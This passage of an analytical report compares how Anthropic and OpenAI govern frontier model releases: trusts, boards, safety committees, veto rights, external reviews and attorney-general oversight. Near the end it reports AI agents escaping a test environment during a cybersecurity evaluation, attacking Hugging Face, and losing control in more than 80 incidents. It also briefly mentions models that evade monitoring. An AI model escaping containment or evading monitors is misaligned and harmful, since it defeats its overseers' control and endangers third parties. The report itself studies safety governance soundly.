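Only the last of these rights, the veto, can stop a model. Consultation guarantees the trustees a chance to comment on a weaker threshold before the board adopts it, and choosing the reviewers makes it harder for the company to pick a friendly one. Both rights are useful to part-time outsiders, who mostly need good information. But the chief executive and the RSO largely control whether the trust gets its veto, since they seem to be the ones who classify the argument.

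The certificate of incorporation also gives the trustees a right to advance notice of certain actions. Before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. If Anthropic planned to transfer a powerful model to another company, the trustees would know in time to ask their directors to intervene. The right does not appear to cover ordinary releases to customers.

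Press accounts disagree about how much power the trust has. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) said that the trust can stop company decisions. CNA said that it advises the leadership on major decisions and appoints most of the board, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concluded that it has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes the trust's power as electing and removing the Class T directors, and adds that the Class T share otherwise carries no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Bilanz is therefore right about the exceptional case in the RSP and, if the trust's directors cooperate, about decisions made by the board. This does not mean that the trustees can halt any release they dislike.

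The trust's veto over some Risk Reports is easier to remove than its power to elect directors. The board can remove the veto by amending the RSP, which only requires consulting the trust, although the trustees could respond by replacing the directors who removed it. The power to elect directors comes from the trust's Class T share, which could not be converted without the trust's consent, at least before the listing.

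### The safety and risk committee

The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Both hold seats that the trust fills. Narasimhan has run the drug company Novartis, so he has experience of an industry where regulators can keep a product off the market until its maker proves it is safe. Anthropic recruited Liddell for his experience in senior management. He was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and later a deputy chief of staff in the White House. Neither has worked in AI safety research.

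The committee's powers are much less clear than its membership. Anthropic does not appear to have published a charter for it, and the published accounts of the prospectus mention no right to delay or veto a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate for the company to defer to the board on such questions. OpenAI, by contrast, has given a committee of its nonprofit's board written authority to halt a release.

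Delaware law lets a board delegate much of its authority to a committee, so Anthropic's board could pass a resolution giving Narasimhan and Liddell a veto over releases, and it may have done so privately. Without such a resolution, the two can investigate and recommend, but they would need at least two more directors to win a vote of the full board.

Their access to staff is also uncertain. Directors can generally demand the company information they need. The RSP requires that some director can receive staff complaints about the RSO, but it doesn't require that director to be on this committee, though that would be natural. It also doesn't guarantee the committee private meetings with the people who test the models. Such meetings would help, because a director who hears about the tests only from the chief executive and the RSO will find it hard to disagree with them.

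### A release that the trustees think unsafe

Suppose Amodei and the RSO approve a Risk Report on a Monday and plan to release the model it covers that Thursday. The report does not rely on the competitor argument, so the company does not need the trust's approval. The trustees receive the report on Tuesday, read the staff's criticism and conclude that the safeguards are inadequate.

The trustees' quickest option is to object, which they can do within hours by telephoning Amodei, the RSO and the directors. This might well work, especially if they have found something specific that the company can fix. But the objection is only advice, and Amodei can reject it the same day.

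They could also request an external review. A good review would strengthen their case, but the release does not have to wait for it. Judging by Anthropic's 30-day target and METR's much later opinion on the July models, the review might take one to four months, during which customers would be using the model.

A board vote is the fastest route to a binding decision. The trust-elected directors could ask for an urgent meeting and perhaps get one within a day or two, depending on the company's rules for calling meetings. If all seven seats are filled and the three other directors support the release, the trust's four directors can stop it 4–3, but only if they all vote against it. If one of them sides with management, the release goes ahead 4–3. If one of the trust's seats is vacant, the vote is tied 3–3, and under the rule that applied before the listing, Amodei would break the tie.

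The trustees cannot order the four directors to vote against the release. Directors owe their duties to the company, and in a public benefit corporation like Anthropic they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public purpose. A director who honestly believes the model is safe should vote to release it, even if the trustees disagree.

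If the vote fails, the trust can replace directors. Removal should be quick, because the trust is the only holder of Class T stock and Delaware generally lets stockholders act by written consent instead of holding a meeting, unless the company's charter forbids it. Finding replacements is harder, but removal alone may not change the result. Suppose two of the trust's four directors support the release and the board votes 5–2 in favour. If the trust removes those two, it still loses 3–2. It has to install two new directors who oppose the release to win 4–3.

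This might take a few days if the trust had suitable candidates ready, but it could otherwise take months. The trust left Kreps's seat empty from May until at least October, though it would presumably act faster in an emergency. As a listed company, Anthropic would also have to announce a director's departure within four business days, so investors, customers and staff would learn of the dispute while the trust was still trying to win it.

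The new majority could then withdraw the model or dismiss Amodei. The trust itself cannot dismiss him or any other employee, as an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to TheWrap in 2023 (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). The founders might meanwhile try to rally the employees to override the trust, but a stockholder vote at a listed company usually takes weeks to organise.

Going to court is unlikely to help the trust. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law allows stockholders to sue if a public benefit corporation's directors fail to balance the interests they are supposed to, but in a listed company the claimants must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The trust has one share with no economic rights, so it would probably need large shareholders to bring the case.

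The likely timetable is roughly as follows. Apart from the external review, these times are estimates:

| Step | What it can achieve | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Objection to management and directors | Persuasion | Hours |
| Vote of the existing board | A binding order to stop | One day to a week |
| External review | Better evidence | One to four months |
| Replacement of directors | A new majority | Days if candidates are ready, otherwise months |
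| Vote of the new board | Withdrawal of the model or dismissal of the chief executive | Days after the new directors join |

In this example, the trust's only realistic way to prevent Thursday's release is to persuade all four of its directors by Wednesday night. Any slower action would come after customers had the model. Anthropic could still withdraw the model, because it does not publish the weights of its main models, but withdrawal would not undo any harm already done.

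A longer gap between approval and release would give the trust much more practical influence without changing anybody's formal rights. If Anthropic gave the board and the trust two weeks' notice, the trustees could question the testers and find out how each director would vote. They would also have time to arrange replacements, but only if they had already prepared a list.

### Is the structure strong enough?

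The best argument for the structure is that it protects risk decisions from investors. Shareholders in an ordinary listed company could threaten to vote out directors who held back a profitable model, but Anthropic's shareholders could not replace any director against the wishes of the founders and the trust. Anthropic has also warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or give up opportunities, which should make a decision to hold back a model easier to defend.

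But investors are only one source of commercial pressure. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it has to earn or raise no matter who elects the board. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put more pressure on the structure. Many employees own stock, so a falling share price could also make them less enthusiastic about a pause.

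The trustees' lack of a financial stake is an advantage, because almost everyone else with a say over a release, including the chief executive and probably the RSO, stands to gain if the company does well. But the directors whom the trustees choose can have a stake. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder, who is Anthropic's lead independent director and holds one of the trust's seats, has 9,410 restricted stock units. According to Financial Express, a charitable fund that he set up also expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million worth of shares in the offering, and Liddell proposed to buy $3 million worth. None of this is improper, and Hastings could not keep the charitable fund's gains for himself. But the people who would vote on a disputed release have money at stake, and one of them sits on the safety and risk committee.

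Defenders also see an advantage in the trust's distance from daily management. A trust that works through a conventional board is probably less likely to cause a sudden crisis. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, its chief executive, in November 2023, and he returned within days after employees revolted and investors pressed for him to come back. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, spent that weekend assuring investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim, but she thought a repeat was possible. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei over safety, his employees and investors could react much as Altman's did.

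Some critics worry that such bodies have too much power. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School told Fortune (2026) that the independent board of Ben & Jerry's could do whatever it wanted, regardless of the damage to its owner, Unilever, and that the board's members were hard to remove. He thought OpenAI's old structure had the same problem. This is a fair complaint for shareholders, but outsiders who might be harmed by a dangerous model would want a body whose members can make a costly decision without being removed.

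Critics who care mainly about safety have the opposite worry, that the founders control too much. The founders elect three directors, run the company and need only the employees' support to overrule the trust. The usual reply is that no single founder has this power. Amodei needs three others to direct the Class F share, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with Elon Musk's concentrated power at SpaceX. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. These points offer more reassurance about one reckless executive than about a mistake shared by all the founders, who have worked together for years and largely agree about AI.

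The trust's lack of AI safety expertise is a serious weakness. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, was one of the first trustees but stepped down in April 2024. The known members since then have come mainly from health, economics, national security, law and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A defender could answer that the trust's main job is to pick good directors, and that it can get technical advice from outside reviewers. Bernanke also knows a great deal about making decisions in a crisis with incomplete information. But none of the directors the trust had elected by October was a safety researcher either. If neither the trustees nor the directors can tell a good risk assessment from a bad one, they will usually have to accept the company's judgement, as Aghion and Tirole's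 model predicts. Appointing an experienced AI safety researcher to the vacant board seat would have helped.

The remaining objection is that the trust's remedies are slow. Defenders can reply that the trust may never need them, because a chief executive who knows that the trustees choose most of his board has a reason to listen before a dispute gets that far. Regular briefings also let the trustees raise concerns early. This is plausible, and if it works, outsiders will see very little evidence of it. But it requires trustees who are willing to remove directors if necessary. Frazier called the reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Their independence is harder for outsiders to judge because the founders helped choose the first trustees, who then elected their successors.

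## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Preparedness team

OpenAI's leadership alone makes the final decisions about risk, whereas Anthropic's chief executive shares them with the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI staff test the model and report their findings to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which judges the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides. The SAG cannot stop a release by withholding consent, so its influence depends mostly on how often leadership takes its advice.

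### From test results to a decision

The fullest account of the procedure is version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced a beta version from December 2023. OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Version 2 still appears to be the latest complete text.

Version 2 covers three kinds of dangerous capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A decision to release a new frontier model goes through these steps:

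1. Staff run automated tests on the model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have become dangerous.
2. They put the results in a Capabilities Report and submit it to the SAG.
3. The SAG reviews the report. It can determine that the model has crossed a threshold, determine that it has not, or recommend a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to misuse the model.
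4. If the model needs safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk.
5. The SAG assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
6. Leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation and makes the final decision.

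The main difference from the beta version, in which OpenAI (2023) set up the SAG, is that the beta gave a dedicated Preparedness team a named place in the procedure:

| Party | Beta version, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness team | "conducts research, evaluations, monitoring, forecasting"; reports monthly to the SAG, leadership and the board | No named role in the rules on decisions |
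| SAG | Assesses each case; its chair "will forward the case" to leadership with draft next steps | "reviews" the reports; can "determine" and "recommend" |
| Leadership | "will make the final decision" | "can approve or reject" recommendations; makes "all final decisions" |
| Board | "may reverse a decision"; receives documents without having to ask | "may reverse a decision"; can require reports |
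| Other staff | Can see reports and decisions, with redactions | "may also request and receive a summary" |

OpenAI defines "Leadership" as the chief executive "or a person designated by them". One person can therefore accept the remaining risk on the company's behalf. Neither version restricts whom the chief executive may designate, so the designee could be an executive whose own product is waiting for approval.

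In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that has reached the High threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do, but leadership can reject its view. Altman could therefore release a model against the group's advice and still claim to have followed the framework, if he concluded that the safeguards were good enough.

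He could not override the SAG entirely unnoticed. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and its reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits on very sensitive information. An employee could spot an override by comparing the recommendation with what OpenAI launched. Outsiders would find it harder, since OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments but not the SAG's recommendation.

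The board also no longer receives information automatically. Under the beta version, the SAG's chair had to share each case with the board when sending it to leadership, and the Preparedness team sent the board its monthly report. Under version 2, the board is promised "visibility into processes" and can demand documents. That is weaker, because directors are unlikely to request papers on a disagreement they have not heard about, and the Safety and Security Committee cannot use its veto well if it does not know there is a reason to.

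### What the SAG decides for itself

The SAG has a few powers beyond giving advice. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. When staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes the final decision. It can also ask for deeper tests when a model seems to be near a Critical threshold, and have independent experts comment on the evidence.

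Later steps depend on the SAG's finding on whether a model has crossed a threshold. For example, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models released on 16 April 2025, records that the SAG reviewed the Preparedness test results and determined that neither model reached the High threshold in any of the three categories. The framework therefore did not require OpenAI to show that its safeguards were adequate for a High model, though OpenAI could still add protections.

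The biological result was probably close. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, reported the day before the launch that OpenAI and Anthropic had each found their most advanced models close to being able to help non-experts create biological weapons. If the SAG had reached the opposite conclusion, staff would have had to document the safeguards and the SAG to assess them before release. Leadership could have rejected that assessment too, but only after seeing much more evidence about the danger. The card gives the group's conclusion but does not name the participants or indicate whether they all agreed.

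OpenAI later became more cautious about close cases. In July 2025 it treated another product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and EU law, describes this practice: the company assumes that a model has crossed a threshold if it cannot rule it out. Under this practice, an SAG member who thinks the tests are inconclusive no longer has to prove that the model is dangerous.

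In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in a model called Astra and had paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company did not say who made the decision, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended the pause, or managers may have ordered it before the group met.

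### Members, dissent and emergencies

OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew. The beta version required leadership to consult the board about these appointments, but version 2 does not mention this. Altman or his designee can therefore choose the advisers and their chair, reject their recommendations, and let a troublesome member's term expire instead of dismissing them.

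OpenAI wants annual terms to combine continuity with new perspectives, and a group whose members change is less likely to get used to approving everything. But members who hope to be reappointed have some reason not to annoy whoever appoints them. Longer terms that leadership could not cut short would give members more independence, even if the SAG remained purely advisory.

Sandhini Agarwal appears to be the only SAG chair OpenAI has identified publicly. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that she had been leading the SAG for two months and was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". Agarwal had been at OpenAI for five years. A single one-year term would have ended in early 2026, but the chair can be reappointed. OpenAI describes the SAG's members as leaders from different parts of the company and does not name them in either version of the framework.

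The framework does not require the SAG to vote, and the chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". If six of eight members opposed a release and the chair supported it, the SAG could still recommend release. Leadership would presumably hear about such a lopsided split, but OpenAI has no written rule requiring this. OpenAI promises to record the group's decision and reasoning, but the record need not include dissenting members' reasons.

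Anthropic handles this better in its Risk Reports, since it has to send the staff's criticism to the board and the trust. OpenAI could similarly attach any dissent to the SAG's recommendation and send both to the Safety and Security Committee. This would take almost no effort and would protect the chair from later accusations of hiding a disagreement.

The framework has a fast-track procedure for severe risks that develop quickly, such as when staff discover that a model is much more dangerous than they thought. OpenAI can ask the SAG to process the report urgently, and the chair is supposed to coordinate with leadership on an immediate response. The framework sets no deadline for this and does not authorise the chair to stop the model alone. Leadership can also act without the SAG. OpenAI states in both versions of the framework that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision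 by refusing to finish its review.

The rule letting leadership act without the SAG's recommendation is useful when leadership wants to shut something down urgently and some SAG members are unavailable, but it applies equally to launches. OpenAI could have limited the rule to stopping or restricting a model, and required a SAG recommendation before any release. Under the rule as written, the SAG cannot hold a model back by saying it has too little time or evidence.

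OpenAI has a "Control Room" system that can stop models in its research work from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. Most of any delay would therefore come from people noticing the problem and deciding to give the instruction, which makes it more important to settle in advance who may give it.

### The Head of Preparedness

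OpenAI advertised for a new Head of Preparedness in December 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that the holder would lead the "technical strategy and execution" of the Preparedness Framework. In practice, this means making sure OpenAI has good tests for dangerous capabilities, understands how people might misuse them, and develops safeguards in time. The salary was $555,000 a year plus equity, according to Rogelberg's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (2025). Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful and that they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately".

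The salary is high, but many senior AI researchers earn much more, so it is not good evidence of the post's rank. The post's written powers are modest. Version 2's rules on decisions do not mention the Head of Preparedness, and OpenAI has not published any rule that lets the holder block a launch. The Frontier Governance Framework allows the holder, the SAG, the head of Safety Systems, the general counsel and several others to propose changes to it. OpenAI's lawyers then oversee the process and help determine which changes the framework needs.

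A Head of Preparedness can still have a lot of informal influence, because leadership would be embarrassed to launch a model while the person in charge of testing it insisted the tests were unfinished. An anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete that Aleksander Mądry, who led the team until July 2024, had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". If this one opinion is right, the influence came from Mądry's standing, and leadership removed it by giving him another job.

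Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI recruited from Anthropic, took the Preparedness post in February 2026. The reporting line above him changed in July, when Johannes Heidecke left as head of safety and Saachi Jain took over, initially on an interim basis. *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reported that the safety department became part of an organisation under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. OpenAI kept the Preparedness post at that point. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers an earlier say in model development and launch decisions.

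In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this to The Next Web, saying it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. In both accounts, the team's work is divided by subject. The Next Web also reported that Scandinaro now works on the implications of AI that can improve itself, a much narrower job than the one OpenAI advertised. It is unclear whether he or anyone else still has the title of Head of Preparedness.

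### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

OpenAI's arrangement has an advantage over a single powerful risk officer because a separate group can question the people who build the tests. Those people can become attached to a test and may not notice what it misses. The group can ask why they chose one threshold and not another, or whether a determined attacker would get better results from the model. At Anthropic, by contrast, Kaplan approved work that he led.

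How well the separation works depends on the evidence that reaches the SAG. If a model scores below all the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it is not High or Critical and recommend no further action. The specialists who choose the tests and thresholds therefore have a lot of control over which models get a closer look.

In a hypothetical case, the automated tests miss one dangerous model in five, and the SAG orders deep dives on a random quarter of the models that pass. If a deep dive always finds the danger, 15 per cent of dangerous models still get through (0.2 × 0.75). Doubling the number of deep dives would reduce this to 10 per cent (0.2 × 0.5). If the specialists instead improved the tests so that they missed only one dangerous model in ten, it would fall to 7.5 per cent (0.1 × 0.75). A good SAG would choose better than at random, but it would usually rely on the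 same specialists to know which results looked suspicious.

This is why splitting the testing work by subject could matter even if nobody lost their job and the SAG's rules stayed the same. The best argument for the split, given in The Next Web, is that engineers can carry on without acting on a central team's warnings. A biologist who works alongside the people training a model may catch a problem sooner and get it fixed without a formal report. But The Next Web also raises the concern that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. Some dangers involve several subjects, such as a model that can both break into computers and evade the systems meant to monitor it.

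The SAG is the obvious place to bring the subjects together, but its members have other jobs, while a full-time team can spend weeks on a problem that crosses departments. The split therefore makes a strong Head of Preparedness more useful. Even without a veto, that person would improve decisions a lot with a guaranteed right to put a single assessment of the whole model before the SAG and to send it unedited to the Safety and Security Committee.

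Managers outside the SAG can also hold up work directly. After OpenAI tightened its rules for training in August 2026, Glaese said that staff could not proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Version 2 gives her post no explicit role in release decisions, but she probably has more day-to-day control over training than the SAG because she manages both the researchers who want to continue and the staff who judge whether the safeguards are ready. Managing both groups also exposes her to some of the same conflict as Kaplan.

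### Reviews during training and internal use

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has covered unreleased models since its beta version, in which the company promised to test models during training whenever their effective computing power had more than doubled. Version 2 is less specific. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model might pose a severe risk before release, the company will choose a suitable point during development to apply the framework. Version 2 also covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems.

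OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the company's safety reviews by requiring one before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. During research, OpenAI trains and tests its frontier models in sealed environments without live internet access. During internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. IT之家 reports that they can also give it broader access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure.

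The review before internal deployment is particularly important because companies can easily decide to deploy a model internally with little formal process. There is no public announcement, and the employees who want the model are colleagues of the people reviewing it. Requiring a review at this stage is a clear improvement on a process built mainly around public releases.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It was still working on a framework for this. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, researchers already track signs of misbehaviour during such training, and these signs inform decisions about whether to continue or change a run.

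The SAG's role here is optional, at least in the November wording. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Part of the reason may be the number of decisions. If staff review ten three-month training runs weekly, they make about 130 decisions in a quarter. A committee of senior people could not study them all properly and would probably approve most of them based on a summary.

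Version 2 partly specifies which determinations go to the SAG. Those about new frontier models for customers must, as must those about significantly more capable internal agents. If it is unclear whether a model is covered, the SAG decides, but only if someone recognises the ambiguity and reports it. A training manager who sincerely believes that a run is routine has no reason to report it, so the SAG will not know that there was anything to decide.

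OpenAI could fix this by requiring a SAG review whenever a model escapes its restrictions, gets a new kind of access to the company's systems, or scores close to a danger threshold. The staff running the weekly reviews would still make most of the decisions, but they would no longer choose which serious cases the SAG sees.

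## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's leadership can reject the SAG's advice and approve a release, but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can still stop it. The committee's members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and none of them works under the chief executive. The SSC had much less power when it began, and OpenAI has not published some of the documents that define its current power.

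### Three versions of the committee

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after the company began training a new frontier model. Its job was "making recommendations to the full Board" on critical safety and security decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, led the committee with fellow directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Five senior employees joined them, including Aleksander Mądry, then Head of Preparedness, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, became the tenth member in June. Six of the ten members therefore worked for OpenAI, including Altman, its chief executive.

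The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes. In September 2024 the board then reduced it to four directors who did not work for the company. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. Altman left, apparently because of concerns about conflicts of interest (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*). According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release.

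The third version came with OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is headquartered, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had reviewed the plan for about a year. Both made the committee part of their terms for not opposing it. California's terms are in a memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar commitments.

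| | May 2024 | September 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bret Taylor | Zico Kolter | Zico Kolter |
| Altman | Member | Not a member | Not a member |
| Employees | Five, plus Altman | None | None |
| Power over releases | "making recommendations to the full Board" | "along with the full board", authority to "delay a release until safety concerns are addressed" | Authority to require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems" |

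### Can the committee stop a release alone?

The phrase "along with the full board" left it unclear in 2024 whether the committee and the board each had the power to delay a launch or had to use it together. The 2025 memorandum omits the phrase and attributes the authority to the committee without requiring anyone else to agree, so on paper the committee can now halt a release alone.

The committee may have had this power all along. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press interview, Kolter said that the agreements with the two states largely confirmed powers the committee already had. OpenAI's 2024 wording may just have been imprecise. The board's resolution of 15 September 2024 defined the committee's authority and would probably settle the question, but OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates critical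 of the restructuring, reviewed the agreements.

Both states also specified that the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. If the SAG finds that a model is below the High threshold, the committee can still halt its release without showing that anybody broke the Preparedness Framework. It can also act on harms that the framework does not track. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's concerns included chatbots' effects on people's mental health, as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

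Altman, as chief executive, has no written right to reverse a halt. The board of OpenAI Group has none either, because the memorandum requires a contract between the company and the Foundation that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. When company directors deal with safety and security, they must also consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. That mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is broad enough that a director could sincerely argue that a release serves it.

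The Foundation's full board is more of a threat to the committee's independence. At the start of 2026, four of the board's eight directors were on the committee, so a vote between the committee and the other directors would have ended 4–4. In July the board added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial services company BNY. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the board and the committee in September. If nobody else has joined or left, five of the eleven directors are on the committee, and the other six could outvote them even if all five agreed.

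Not For Private Gain found that six directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Five of them are among the six directors outside the committee: Altman, Taylor, Vélez, Vince and Adebayo Ogunlesi. Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The sixth, D'Angelo, sits on the committee, and his company Quora is a major OpenAI customer. These ties make the full board a less convincing safeguard than the committee, though they do not mean that the directors would vote to release a dangerous model.

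California's memorandum has no rule on whether the full board can overturn a halt. Under Delaware law, a committee generally gets its powers from the board, which can change its members or take the powers back. But OpenAI agreed that the committee would "continue to have" the authority to halt releases, so overturning a halt would arguably breach the agreement.

A board that wanted a more compliant committee could instead change its members. The memorandum requires OpenAI to give California advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but not of changes to its membership. It made Kolter chair at the time of the restructuring but doesn't require OpenAI to keep him. Any successor must be a director of the Foundation and not of the company. Christiano is currently the only eligible successor, unless another Foundation director leaves the company's board or a new director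 joins the Foundation's.

### Training and internal use

The committee's power is clearest over "the release of models or AI systems", which does not include training a model and probably does not include letting employees use it. Its approval right is wider, covering the company's actions relating to safety and security in "model development and deployment". On a natural reading, development includes training and deployment includes internal use.

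The details are in the contract between the Foundation and the company, which OpenAI has not published. Nor has it publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security matter, as Not For Private Gain notes. California agreed that the approval right would be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, so its scope depends on a practice that outsiders know very little about. The committee may well be able to stop a training run, but the public documents do not establish this.

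In November 2026, OpenAI gave the committee the role of overseeing decisions during research and internal deployment. This does not settle the question, because overseeing a decision can mean approving it beforehand or just receiving a summary afterwards. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing the contract, perhaps with commercial details redacted.

The distinction became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not asked anybody to approve the release of the models being tested, so a committee that could halt only releases would have had nothing to veto before the attack.

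### What the attorneys general can do

Before the restructuring, the committee's power rested on a decision of OpenAI's own board. Now two state governments have an interest in it as well. The California Attorney General obtained several rights that would help it notice and challenge an attempt to weaken the committee:

- OpenAI must promptly provide the contract that contains the committee's approval right, and any material amendments to it.
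- The Foundation must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority.
- Directors from the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff four times a year.
- The superior court in San Francisco resolves disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

The right to notice of changes to the committee is limited because it has no minimum period, so a day's warning might technically be enough. OpenAI must give at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to certain other changes, such as a change in who controls the company or a move of its headquarters out of California. California can object or go to court, but OpenAI does not need its consent. The attorney general can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that require the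 21 days' notice, not to check whether the committee was right to allow a model's release.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which could include replacing the committee's chair. She also represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

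If OpenAI released a model after the committee had voted to halt it, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could ask the San Francisco court to enforce the memorandum. The court might order OpenAI to withdraw the model until the committee approved it. Bonta could also argue that he agreed not to oppose the restructuring because of promises that OpenAI had since broken. Jennings could bring her own case in Delaware. An order about the model seems more realistic than one undoing the restructuring, which a court would probably be reluctant to do a year later, after investors had put in billions of dollars.

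Before acting, either attorney general would have to find out that OpenAI had ignored the committee. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to tell California when the committee halts a release or when someone ignores the halt. An employee or committee member could report it, and Kolter would have a strong reason to, but California's meetings are with a different committee of the Foundation's board. The simplest fix would be to require the chair to notify both states within a day if OpenAI released a model against the committee's decision.

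Bonta sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports claims of unfair business practices and public nuisance, not a breach of the memorandum. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about it. In a statement quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he blamed "an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

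The fines may be small. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the complaint refers to more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the fines would total $400,000, although it could count many more if it treated each misled customer as a separate violation. The other remedies would be more serious for OpenAI. They include giving up profits from the alleged violations and obeying court orders about how it tests models.

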